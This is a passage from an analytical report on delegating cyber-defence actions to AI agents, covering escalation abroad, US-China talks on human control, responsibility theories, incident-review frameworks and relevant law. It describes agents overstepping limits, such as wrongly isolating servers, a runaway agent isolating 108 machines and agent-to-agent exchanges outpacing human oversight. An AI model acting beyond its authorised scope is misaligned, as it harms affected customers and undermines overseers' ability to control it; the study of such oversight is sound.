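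Oktenli proposes enforcing such a rule by having the system wait for a fixed period before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive. Like other limits, this check would run outside the AI model. As discussed earlier, it seems better for an agent to keep isolating a few laptops if its stop system fails. Aborting by default makes more sense for actions abroad, where doing nothing usually leaves the defender's other protections in place.

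Supporters of delegation answer that adversaries will not wait for approval. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that a defender who keeps a person at the point of decision can't match an opponent who lets machines complete the whole cycle. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, which found that the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to the first observed attack using it fell below a month in 2025, then below a week and later a day in 2026. The article adds that a reviewer who can't properly check the system's decisions slows it down without making it safer, which is consistent with the experiment on Claude Code.

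Military commanders can set limits on what they delegate. They already work within rules of engagement, which state when and against whom their forces may act. A commander could allow an agent to disable ten named command servers during the next 48 hours, but only in countries that have consented, and only after staff have checked which other services use the servers. The agent would then choose when to act, but people would already have considered the consequences for other countries.

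The Cipher Brief's main example, however, does not support delegation abroad, because it takes place on the defender's own network, where an AI system that finds a flaw must wait for a person before installing the fix. The article calls for rules that distinguish reversible from irreversible actions and contained from uncontained effects. Disabling a foreign server is often irreversible and has uncontained effects. Speed is a good reason to let an agent install a fix at home, but a much weaker reason to let it enter a foreign telephone company's network.

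How much weaker the case for acting is depends on what the action abroad adds to defences at home. In the earlier payroll example, acting immediately could avoid a loss of 20 if the attack was real. Suppose blocking the traffic at home avoids 16 of that, and disabling the foreign server avoids the other 4. If retaliation would cause a loss of 2,000, disabling the server is worthwhile only if the probability of retaliation is below 4 / 2,000, or 0.2%. Nobody can estimate a foreign government's reaction that precisely in 40 seconds. If the server were about to shut down a hospital and no defence at home would work, the benefit could be far greater than 4 and the case for acting much stronger.

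The historical record gives some reason to think retaliation is unlikely. In 2019, Borghard and Lonergan argued in another article that cyber operations are poor tools for escalation because they take a long time to prepare and their effects are uncertain and often limited. That June, after Iran shot down a US drone, Trump called off air strikes, and the US instead used a cyber operation against Iranian military computers. The crisis did not grow into a war. But in May 2019, during fighting in Gaza, Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas's cyber operatives, so hacking can provoke a physical response, at least when the two sides are already fighting.

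This record comes almost entirely from operations that people planned and approved. AI agents can shorten the preparation that Borghard and Lonergan identified as one source of restraint, so past calm is weaker evidence that exchanges between agents will stay contained. Human approval is the better default in peacetime for actions outside a defender's network. Delegation within narrow rules is easier to justify during an armed conflict, when the other side is already using force and commanders have studied the targets. Even then, a mistake in a neutral country could bring a new opponent into the conflict.

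### What Trump and Xi agreed about human control

The US and China have discussed limits on military AI at the highest level, but it is unclear what they agreed. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

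Bessent first applied the agreement to "any military decisions", but then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that people must be involved before either side launches a major operation. The broader wording would require a person to take part in a military agent's decision to disable one foreign server. The narrower wording might not, because a person could approve a campaign and leave thousands of later steps to agents, or because disabling one server might not count as major.

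China's published account is less specific. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should cooperate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, so it does not confirm the agreement Bessent described. Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

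An earlier understanding on nuclear weapons was firmer. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The White House put this in a written statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The subject was also easier to define because it concerned a decision that leaders expect never to make, while a military cyber agent might make hundreds of decisions in an hour.

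Neither country could easily verify a promise about those decisions. A command to shut down a server looks the same whether a person approved it or an agent chose it. Logs could show who approved an action, but a military would be reluctant to give its opponent records of its cyber operations. Each side would still benefit from applying the rule to its own forces, even without proof that the other had done so, because one restrained agent is enough to stop an exchange like the one between A and B.

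China and the United States have made more concrete progress on communication. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, after a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

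Such a channel would help with cyber incidents only if the agents left people time to use it. Even with a perfect telephone line between their capitals, A and B in the example could exchange 15 actions before anyone picked up the phone. It would help if both states also committed that, outside an armed conflict, no agent may act on foreign systems in response to an apparent attack by the other state until a person has tried the channel. Meanwhile, each side's agents could continue to block traffic and isolate machines on their own networks.

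## Who is responsible when a delegated decision goes wrong

An agent that acts only on its own company's network can still harm people who never agreed to its use, even if it is unlikely to start a war. In the SecODD scenario from Kang and colleagues, customers lost a service because an agent mistook a data migration for ransomware and isolated a server. No person chose to isolate the server, so it isn't obvious who should explain the outage or who could fairly be blamed.

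### Causing harm, being to blame and having to answer for it

The agent caused the outage, in the sense that the server would have stayed online if the agent had done nothing. But a person is to blame only if they did something wrong, knew or should have known the risk, and could have acted differently. An engineer might be to blame, for example, for ignoring a request to connect the agent to the company's calendar of planned changes. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences. That duty may fall on the head of security, even though they gave the engineer clear instructions and did nothing wrong.

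People use "responsible" for all of these, and the confusion leads to bad decisions. A company may conclude that nobody has to answer for a failure because nobody is to blame, or it may blame the last person to operate the system because somebody has to answer for it.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is justly responsible. His argument has four steps:

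1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is responsible while the machine keeps to the specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
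3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Neither therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Matthias doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines, so it has to address the responsibility gap in morality and law.

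The third step fits defensive agents imperfectly, because many of them run on a model that stays the same until the vendor updates it. They are still hard to predict, since what they do depends on what they read, including text an attacker may have planted. The first step is weaker. A commander can't predict which laptop the agent will wrongly isolate, but can find out that about one isolation in 20 is wrong and decide whether to accept that. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer, because a figure for all lifts guarantees nothing about any one of them. Yet people are routinely held responsible for known risks. A haulage firm that sends out lorries with worn brakes is responsible when one crashes, even if it couldn't have known which one would.

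Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons. He starts from the premise that a war is just only if somebody can justly answer for the deaths in it. He then imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, and rules out each candidate for responsibility:

- The programmers may have disclosed the risk, in which case whoever deployed the aircraft took it on. And if the machine really makes its own choices, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
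- The commanding officer answers for a stray artillery shell, because firing it means accepting that risk. But if the aircraft chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence the choice without determining it, and punishment would be unfair.
- The machine can't be responsible unless people can punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they do. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be responsible for their actions.

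Most cyber response is an easier case because companies already accept, and insure against, some losses that are nobody's fault. Sparrow's opening premise therefore has much less force for a payroll outage than for a death, though it regains some force if an agent is allowed to isolate a hospital's heart monitors. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons, which are autonomous only in a limited sense, raise no new problem of responsibility. An agent with a short list of permitted actions seems closer to the artillery shell than to his imagined aircraft, although it chooses which machines to isolate.

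Sparrow doubts that human approval would solve the problem for long, since faster combat would make the approver a handicap. He also points out that even when a person makes the final decision, it may depend on the computer's, as when a pilot fires on an aircraft that a computer has wrongly labeled hostile. An analyst who approves an isolation based on the agent's evidence is in much the same position.

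### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. But they think a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the machine does, even if that person did not cause it. They call this "blank check" responsibility.

In a company, the head of security could sign for everything the agent does. Customers would then know whom to ask, and the head of security would have a strong reason to test the agent before signing. The head of security would have to answer for the agent's mistakes but wouldn't be to blame for one that nobody could have foreseen, and the company shouldn't pretend otherwise.

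The arrangement is fair only if the signatory can refuse to sign and can narrow the agent's authority. A junior manager who signs because a director insists can do neither. Limits set in advance, such as the earlier cap of five laptops per incident, also make the promise more reasonable because they restrict what the signatory must answer for.

### Control as understanding

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define precisely "meaningful human control", the phrase DiNapoli would use instead of the loop vocabulary. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They treat the machine as part of that process and derive two conditions that any system under meaningful human control must meet.

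They call one condition tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. To test this, one has to ask what the system would do if the facts were different. They give the example of image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An agent that isolates any server renaming files in bulk could look just as reliable in a month without migrations, even though it responds to the renaming rather than to an attack.

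The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. A gap opens when different people hold these two kinds of understanding. For example, the vendor's programmers may know that the agent confuses migrations with ransomware but assume that the customer's commander will deal with it, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the agent.

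This is a good answer to Matthias, because it doesn't require anyone to predict each action. It also implies that organisations create the gap and can repair it, for instance by training the commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make this check practical. A vendor that won't disclose its system's false-alarm rate fails in the designer's duty.

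The theory doesn't settle how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or whose reasons matter most when the security team wants an intruder stopped and customers want the service to stay up. Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee good results, since a system under such control can still serve a bad purpose. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven usefully suggest changing the surroundings when a machine can't cope with them. For example, they would give self-driving cars separate lanes if the cars can't handle cyclists. The earlier rule against acting during planned changes works the same way, because the agent never has to tell a migration from an attack.

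### When the nearest person takes the blame

While philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the wrong person can be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

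At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to "human error".

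The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Airbus had begun replacing this type of sensor because of icing, but not yet on that plane. Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. A company that certifies its agent as safe "because an analyst approves every action" puts the analyst in the same position.

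Elish does not deny that the operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that public attention stopped with them. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in safety features, which would probably have braked in time. Soon afterwards the local police chief suggested that the company was unlikely to be at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Police had found that she was probably streaming a television show, so some blame was fair, but a company that pays someone to watch a car drive itself for hours should expect lapses.

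Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press coverage and lawsuits focused on the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians couldn't see that the machine was malfunctioning, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. This suggests that an analyst is most exposed when an outage is in the news the next morning and the log shows their approval. Elish chose a few well-known accidents, so her work can't show how common the pattern is.

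In a 2020 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge imagined crashes of cars controlled jointly by two drivers, such as a human and a machine. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both the human and the machine made errors, people blamed the machine less than the human. If an AI agent proposes the wrong isolation and an analyst approves it, both have made an error, so the analyst may get more than a fair share of the blame.

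People may also expect AI systems to act where they would forgive a person for hesitating. Bertram Malle and colleagues found in 2015 that people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. If the same holds for cyberattacks, vendors have a reason to make their agents too quick to isolate computers. Both studies used hypothetical life-and-death cases, and neither tested security teams.

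### What approval and command do to blame

Approval leaves a clear record of one person's decision. Suppose an analyst approves isolating a healthy server during the earlier surge of 40 requests an hour, when each of the two approvers had three minutes per request. The log records the analyst's name and the time, but not who decided to have two approvers instead of four.

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let the dangerous command through. If an analyst does what most people would have done, blaming that analyst mainly punishes bad luck. When most people fail at a task, its designer usually deserves more of the blame, though a widespread failing isn't always an excuse, since a whole team can be careless. It is fair to blame an approver who had time to review the request, evidence from outside the agent and real freedom to refuse, such as an analyst who had all three and approved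 the only request of a quiet night in four seconds without opening the evidence.

Human-in-command oversight moves the blame to people who had weeks to think, could test the agent and could ask which servers payroll depends on. Michael Santoro, a management professor, defends this in another article for the Modern War Institute. He argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest. For him, the important choice is how to balance missed threats against harm to innocent people, and he wants commanders and designers to make it before anyone uses the system. Operators would then watch for signs that the system as a whole was failing. Santoro gives no data on overrides, though Anthropic's results are consistent with his argument.

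He would also hold everyone in the chain accountable, but not equally. An engineer who followed the established protocols in good faith would be less accountable than one who ignored known failures, and the same distinction would apply to the official who bought the system. This is fairer than looking for a single culprit, but when ten people are each a little to blame, nobody may explain to customers what happened. A company can avoid this by naming one person who has to answer to outsiders, however it divides the blame internally.

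The person who answers for a defensive agent shouldn't be too far from its operation. A chief executive who signs a policy on such agents without understanding it will be responsible in name only. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a former war-crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software, whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately and how well its operators were trained. They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure requires it. A simpler check would be to ask the agent's commander which servers it may isolate, how often it is wrong and who can stop it outside working hours. If the commander can't answer, the company should train them or choose someone else.

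### The comparison with military command responsibility

Military law already makes some people responsible for acts they neither ordered nor saw. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. This applies if the commander knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The knowledge requirement is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

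Rank alone is therefore not enough to make a commander responsible. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, of crimes that his troops committed in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had not properly considered how little a distant commander could do to investigate troops in a foreign country.

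The two tests for holding a commander responsible for war crimes, knowledge and the power to prevent them, also work well for deciding whether an agent's commander is to blame for a wrong isolation. A head of security who reads two reports of false isolations during migrations and renews the agent's authority unchanged meets both tests, because they knew about the problem and could have prevented it. If the problem arose because the vendor changed the model without telling anyone, the head of security did not know, but may still be to blame for signing a contract that allowed this.

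The comparison fits less well in other respects. Before an incident, an agent's commander can know more about the agent and have more power over it than a general does with soldiers, because software can record every action and enforce every limit. Once an incident begins, the commander may have almost no knowledge or power. In the earlier example, the runaway agent had isolated 108 machines by the time the analyst decided to stop it. Most of the commander's duty to prevent harm therefore applies before the agent acts.

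In military law, a commander's guilt adds to that of the soldiers who committed the crime, so the soldiers can still stand trial if the court acquits the commander. Because an AI agent can't stand trial, a company that held people responsible only when they knew of a problem and had the power to prevent it would sometimes have nobody to hold responsible. Those are good tests of blame, but a company shouldn't use them to decide who must answer for an agent's decisions. It should decide that when it grants the agent its authority.

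### The false alarm during a data migration

Kang and colleagues propose a way to review such incidents. For each party, investigators establish its role, what it had the authority to do, what it had a duty to do and which records show whether it did so. The paper treats the company and its supervisor together, but separating them makes the scenario clearer:

| Party | Authority | Duty | Records |
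|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer, the company that runs the agent | Suspend the agent's authority | Write the agent's scope and keep it up to date | Each version of the scope |
| Supervisor in the security operations centre | Tell the agent to hand over control or halt | Approve high-impact actions; rehearse overrides and reversals | Logs of approvals, halts and drills |
| Vendor of the agent | Send safety updates; warn of declining accuracy; withdraw playbooks | Test the agent; disclose its known limits; deliver updates on time | Model and policy versions; test reports |
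| Managed-service provider, an outside firm that monitors the network | Hold actions that await approval; report the incident | Monitor as the contract requires; preserve data; help investigators | Log of decisions it handed up; contract performance reports |

In the scenario, the deployer bears most of the responsibility because it approved the migration but did not tell the agent or include the migration in the agent's scope. The supervisor could override the agent quickly enough, and the reversal worked. They could not be expected to rewrite the scope in the middle of the night, so there is little reason to blame them.

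The vendor's share of the blame depends on its test reports. Kang and colleagues fault the supplier for not testing how the agent responds when the kind of data it receives changes. If the vendor knew that bulk renaming caused false alarms and said nothing, it is to blame. If it warned the company, then by Sparrow's point about disclosed risks, the company took on the risk by using the agent anyway. The managed-service provider could hold only actions awaiting approval, and this one wasn't. It would be at fault if its contract required it to watch for migrations, or if it lost the data investigators needed.

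Kang and colleagues treat the agent's response in this scenario as reversible, but it may count as high-impact under their own rules. Besides isolating the server, the agent ended users' sessions and froze an account that a program uses. Elsewhere, the paper gives freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action. The rules require two people to approve high-impact actions that affect accounts or customer-facing systems. If the response were classified as high-impact, the company would fail the human oversight check that it passes in the paper.

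### The records and the seven conditions

Investigators need a record of the data the agent received, the versions of the model and rules it used, its level of confidence, the alternatives it considered, the commands it ran and any attempts to override it. Kang and colleagues propose storing this record where the agent can't alter it and, for high-impact uses, sending it there over a one-way connection. They would also give each model, prompt, policy and playbook an identifier, so that investigators could trace a bad decision to, for example, a playbook that the vendor had changed the week before.

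By default, a company passes the evidence check if at least 95% of the required records are available. That could be too lenient. If 38 of 40 records are available but the missing two are the migration notice and the agent's command log, the company still passes, even though nobody can tell whether the agent knew about the migration. Making a few records compulsory would be safer.

The framework's test of due care has seven conditions, and a deployment must meet all of them:

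1. The company has declared the agent's scope and a list of forbidden actions, and keeps track of versions.
2. High-impact actions have authorisation beforehand and a human review within a time limit.
3. Independent testers have attacked the agent and run it in "shadow mode", where it proposes actions without taking them, within the declared scope.
4. The logs reveal any tampering.
5. The company installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
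6. People can override the agent through more than one channel, and the company rehearses overrides and reversals on a published schedule.
7. The company reports incidents to the responsible registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

Kang and colleagues call this a "safe harbor" but say it gives no automatic legal immunity. It is a way to organise evidence that the company took proper care. A company could meet all seven conditions and still run an agent that often mistakes migrations for attacks, if the testers never tried a migration.

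### What the apportionment formula measures

The conditions also feed into a formula for how strongly an incident counts against the deployer:

score = α × *outside* + β × (1 − *P*) + γ × *violated*

*Outside* is 1 if the action was outside the agent's scope and 0 otherwise. *P* is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the agent in time, and *violated* is 1 if the company materially failed one of the seven conditions. Whoever sets the policy chooses the nonnegative weights α, β and γ.

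Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and 2, and the false alarm happens at night, when *P* is 0.74 as in the earlier example. The action was outside the scope, so the score is 5 + 3 × 0.26 = 5.78. If investigators decide that leaving out the migration was also a material failure of the first condition, the score rises to 7.78.

Under these weights, a company would benefit from claiming too much authority for its agent. If it had declared that the agent could act during migrations, the same outage would score only 0.78. Skipping the test that independent testers should have run during a migration would add 2, but the total of 2.78 is still less than half of 5.78. To remove this advantage, γ has to be at least as large as α.

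The middle term has a different weakness, which is that a company can lower its score by keeping a supervisor on duty, even one who has no chance of noticing the mistake. Reviewers who then asked why the supervisor didn't act would create a moral crumple zone. They should also check what the supervisor's screen showed.

Kang and colleagues say the formula structures a review and does not compute damages. An outage that costs £1,000 gets the same score as one that costs £10 million, so a court could not work out what each party owes by dividing the score among them. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that companies using AI agents need to settle what each party may do, who can halt the agent, how to prove afterwards what it did and who bears the cost. SecODD helps with the first three, but who pays for the failed migration depends on contracts, insurance and the law.

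## What the law requires of the people in charge

The customers who lost their service in the failed migration would have to sue the company rather than the agent, because no major legal system treats an AI system as a person. How much they recovered would depend mostly on their contract. People without a contract may get nothing, since English and American courts seldom award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. Regulators can penalise a company for poor preparation even if no customer proves a loss, and in the EU some can also act against its managers.

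### Boards in the European Union

NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health care, transport and digital services. Article 20 requires an organisation's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. These measures include incident handling, business continuity and supplier security. Member states must make it possible to hold the management body liable if the organisation breaks the rules on these measures.

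Article 20 mentions neither AI agents nor approvals. If an analyst approved the wrong isolation, the board still had a duty to oversee the procedure that gave the analyst three minutes per request, and if the agent acted alone, the board had the same duty to oversee the agent's limits. The outage doesn't prove a breach in either case, because the directive requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and a company with good measures can still have an outage.

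For organisations that NIS2 calls essential, national law must set the maximum fine to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of €40 million. If other measures fail, regulators can also seek to have the chief executive barred from managing the organisation until it fixes the problem.

Personal liability varies because each member state writes its own version of the directive. Germany's version makes managers who neglect these duties liable to their own company under ordinary company law. It doesn't give customers a new claim against them.

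The company may also have to report the outage. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, integrity, authenticity or confidentiality of data or services, whether or not an attacker caused it. If the agent's mistake severely disrupts a service, the company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. SecODD, by Kang and colleagues, uses almost the same timetable.

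Banks, insurers and other financial firms are subject to a stricter law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 5 gives the management body "ultimate responsibility" for managing the firm's IT risks. It must define who does what, approve and regularly review the response and recovery plans, and keep its own knowledge up to date. A firm that buys the agent from a vendor keeps these duties, because Article 28 leaves the firm fully responsible for compliance. Regulators can also penalise individual managers whom national law holds responsible for a breach of DORA.

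DORA comes close to requiring human-in-command oversight, although it never uses the term. Its weakness is that a board can approve a 60-page policy even if no director can name the servers the agent may isolate. The training duty should make this less common, but a regulator would have to question the directors to find out whether it does.

### Britain's unfinished bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was not yet law in early December 2026, would replace parts of the UK's older rules. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December. The bill would require regulated organisations to report a serious incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72. Managed-service providers, data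 centres and some digital services would also have to notify any customers the incident had probably harmed. An outside firm that ran a defensive agent for 200 companies could therefore have to explain the agent's mistakes to all of them.

The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would not make executives personally liable. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of annual turnover, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. *MPs vote against boardroom cybersecurity legislation* (Hinks, 2026) reported in February that the Commons had rejected an attempt to put duties on boards. In the Lords, Baroness Morgan and Baroness Kidron proposed a clause that would have made senior executives liable for failures that occurred with their "consent or connivance", according to UK Parliament's amendment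 papers for the bill. The government replied that the fines were large enough and that later regulations would require governance at board level.

Peers defeated the government twice in October, but on other subjects. They voted for regular reviews of the law and a register of foreign powers that threaten British cybersecurity (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled its own amendment on 19 October to help it learn how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats, but left the details to later regulations. ComplianceHub.Wiki expects most of the bill to have no practical effect until about 2028.

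British directors already face some personal liability. The Companies Act 2006 requires them to use reasonable care, skill and diligence, and a company can sue a director who doesn't. The company's other directors usually decide whether to sue, so the risk matters most after a takeover or an insolvency.

### A fine for acting too slowly

Data-protection law already applies to slow containment. In March 2023 an employee's device at the British outsourcing company Capita downloaded a malicious file, and Capita's security software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. Staff took 58 hours to quarantine the device, against a target of one hour, and the attackers stole data about 6.6 million people. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office fined Capita £14 million. Among other failings, it found that the security operations centre had too few staff.

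No AI agent was involved, and the regulator fined the company, not the analysts. But the case suggests that keeping a person in the loop may not always be the legally cautious choice. A company that requires approval for every isolation but employs two approvers for 40 requests an hour may have to explain a delay like the 58 hours in this case. It could avoid this by hiring more approvers or by letting an agent isolate laptops, and the law doesn't specify which.

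Organisations remain responsible for how they process data even when they let an AI agent act, according to the regulator's January 2026 report on agentic AI, which the consultancy Forvis Mazars quotes in *Agentic AI from principles to practice*. Data-protection law also requires organisations to keep personal data available, so a hospital could be in breach if its agent needlessly cut off patient records.

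### What US companies must tell investors

US securities law deals mainly with disclosure. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company can't delay that decision unreasonably. Each year, it must also describe how its board oversees cyber risk and what part management plays.

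The rules make no exception for an incident that software caused or an analyst approved, but they apply only to an "unauthorized occurrence". The SEC said in 2023 that an accident can be one. It is unclear whether that includes an agent mistakenly isolating a server within its written limits, since the company had authorised it to isolate servers. A company that used this argument to stay silent about an expensive outage would be taking a considerable risk, because its next quarterly report could then mislead investors.

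Delaware law protects directors well. After the attack on the software company SolarWinds, disclosed in December 2020, shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown bad faith, and weak oversight alone was not enough. A board that never discussed its defensive agent might well survive such a suit in Delaware but still breach Article 20 of NIS2 in Germany.

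### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight of AI, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation using the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

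Neither article requires a person to approve each action, apart from a special rule for systems that identify people by their bodies or faces. A company could comply through human-on-the-loop oversight, in which a trained analyst watches the agent and has a working stop control. But Article 26 requires the overseer to have "authority", so an analyst who has to wake a manager before stopping the agent would probably not qualify.

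### Whether the Act reaches defensive agents

Most defensive agents probably fall outside these articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. But Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. Its examples of safety components are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres.

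Suppose a water company has an agent that isolates infected machines. The recital excludes the agent if it does nothing else. But the Act may apply if the agent also monitors pipe pressure and shuts off pumps to prevent a burst, because it is then no longer used only for cybersecurity.

Under the recital, classification depends on the agent's purpose, regardless of the harm its mistakes could cause. An agent that wrongly isolates the pump controls could cause the same flood as a faulty pressure monitor, yet only the monitor would be high-risk. A court could disagree, because recitals guide interpretation but don't override the articles, and the Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component partly as one whose failure endangers people or property. However, the recital is so specific that the agent seems more likely to be excluded from the high-risk category.

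Some agents might also count as high-risk because the list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of workers. A tool that scores employees on how likely they are to steal data could qualify, even if the company bought it for security. An agent that disables a clerk's account because an intruder is using it is much harder to fit into this category.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. This exclusion covers an army's defensive agent but not a bank's, even if the intruder works for a foreign government, because the bank is protecting its own business. If a vendor sells the same agent to both, the exclusion covers only the army's use.

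Even a high-risk agent would not have to meet Articles 14 and 26 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, fines for breaking them can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A company buying an agent before then could copy the two articles into its contract and policy, since they describe sensible practice and cost little to adopt early.

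### Two security officers in court

Security officers who worry about being held responsible for an AI agent's actions often think of two American cases. In the first, hackers copied data about 57 million Uber passengers and drivers in 2016, when Joe Sullivan was the company's chief security officer. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency days before he learned of the new one. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data.

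A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a crime. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in March 2025. The prosecution did not depend on how quickly Uber had shut the hackers out or what tools it had used.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud, its first such case against a chief information security officer. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had described the cyberattack on its systems. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website, published years before the attack became public, had exaggerated the company's password and access controls. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, so Brown paid nothing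 and no court found him liable.

Both cases depended on what the company told outsiders, and neither led to punishment for a decision made while containing an attack. That should reassure an officer who honestly misjudges when to let an agent isolate a server, but worry one who tells customers that "a person approves every action" when that is untrue. An officer could make this claim by mistake, because Microsoft Defender can act without approval under a setting that seems to require it. The mistake would not be fraud, but repeating the claim after seeing unapproved actions in the agent's log might be.

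### What the vendor owes

Software contracts usually cap what the vendor has to pay, often at a year's fees. If a company pays £200,000 a year for an agent that causes a £10 million outage, such a cap would let it recover at most 2% of its loss. The contract may also exclude lost profits, which make up most of the cost of many outages. English law requires caps in a vendor's standard terms to be reasonable, but judges are reluctant to strike them down for a large company that could have negotiated or bought insurance.

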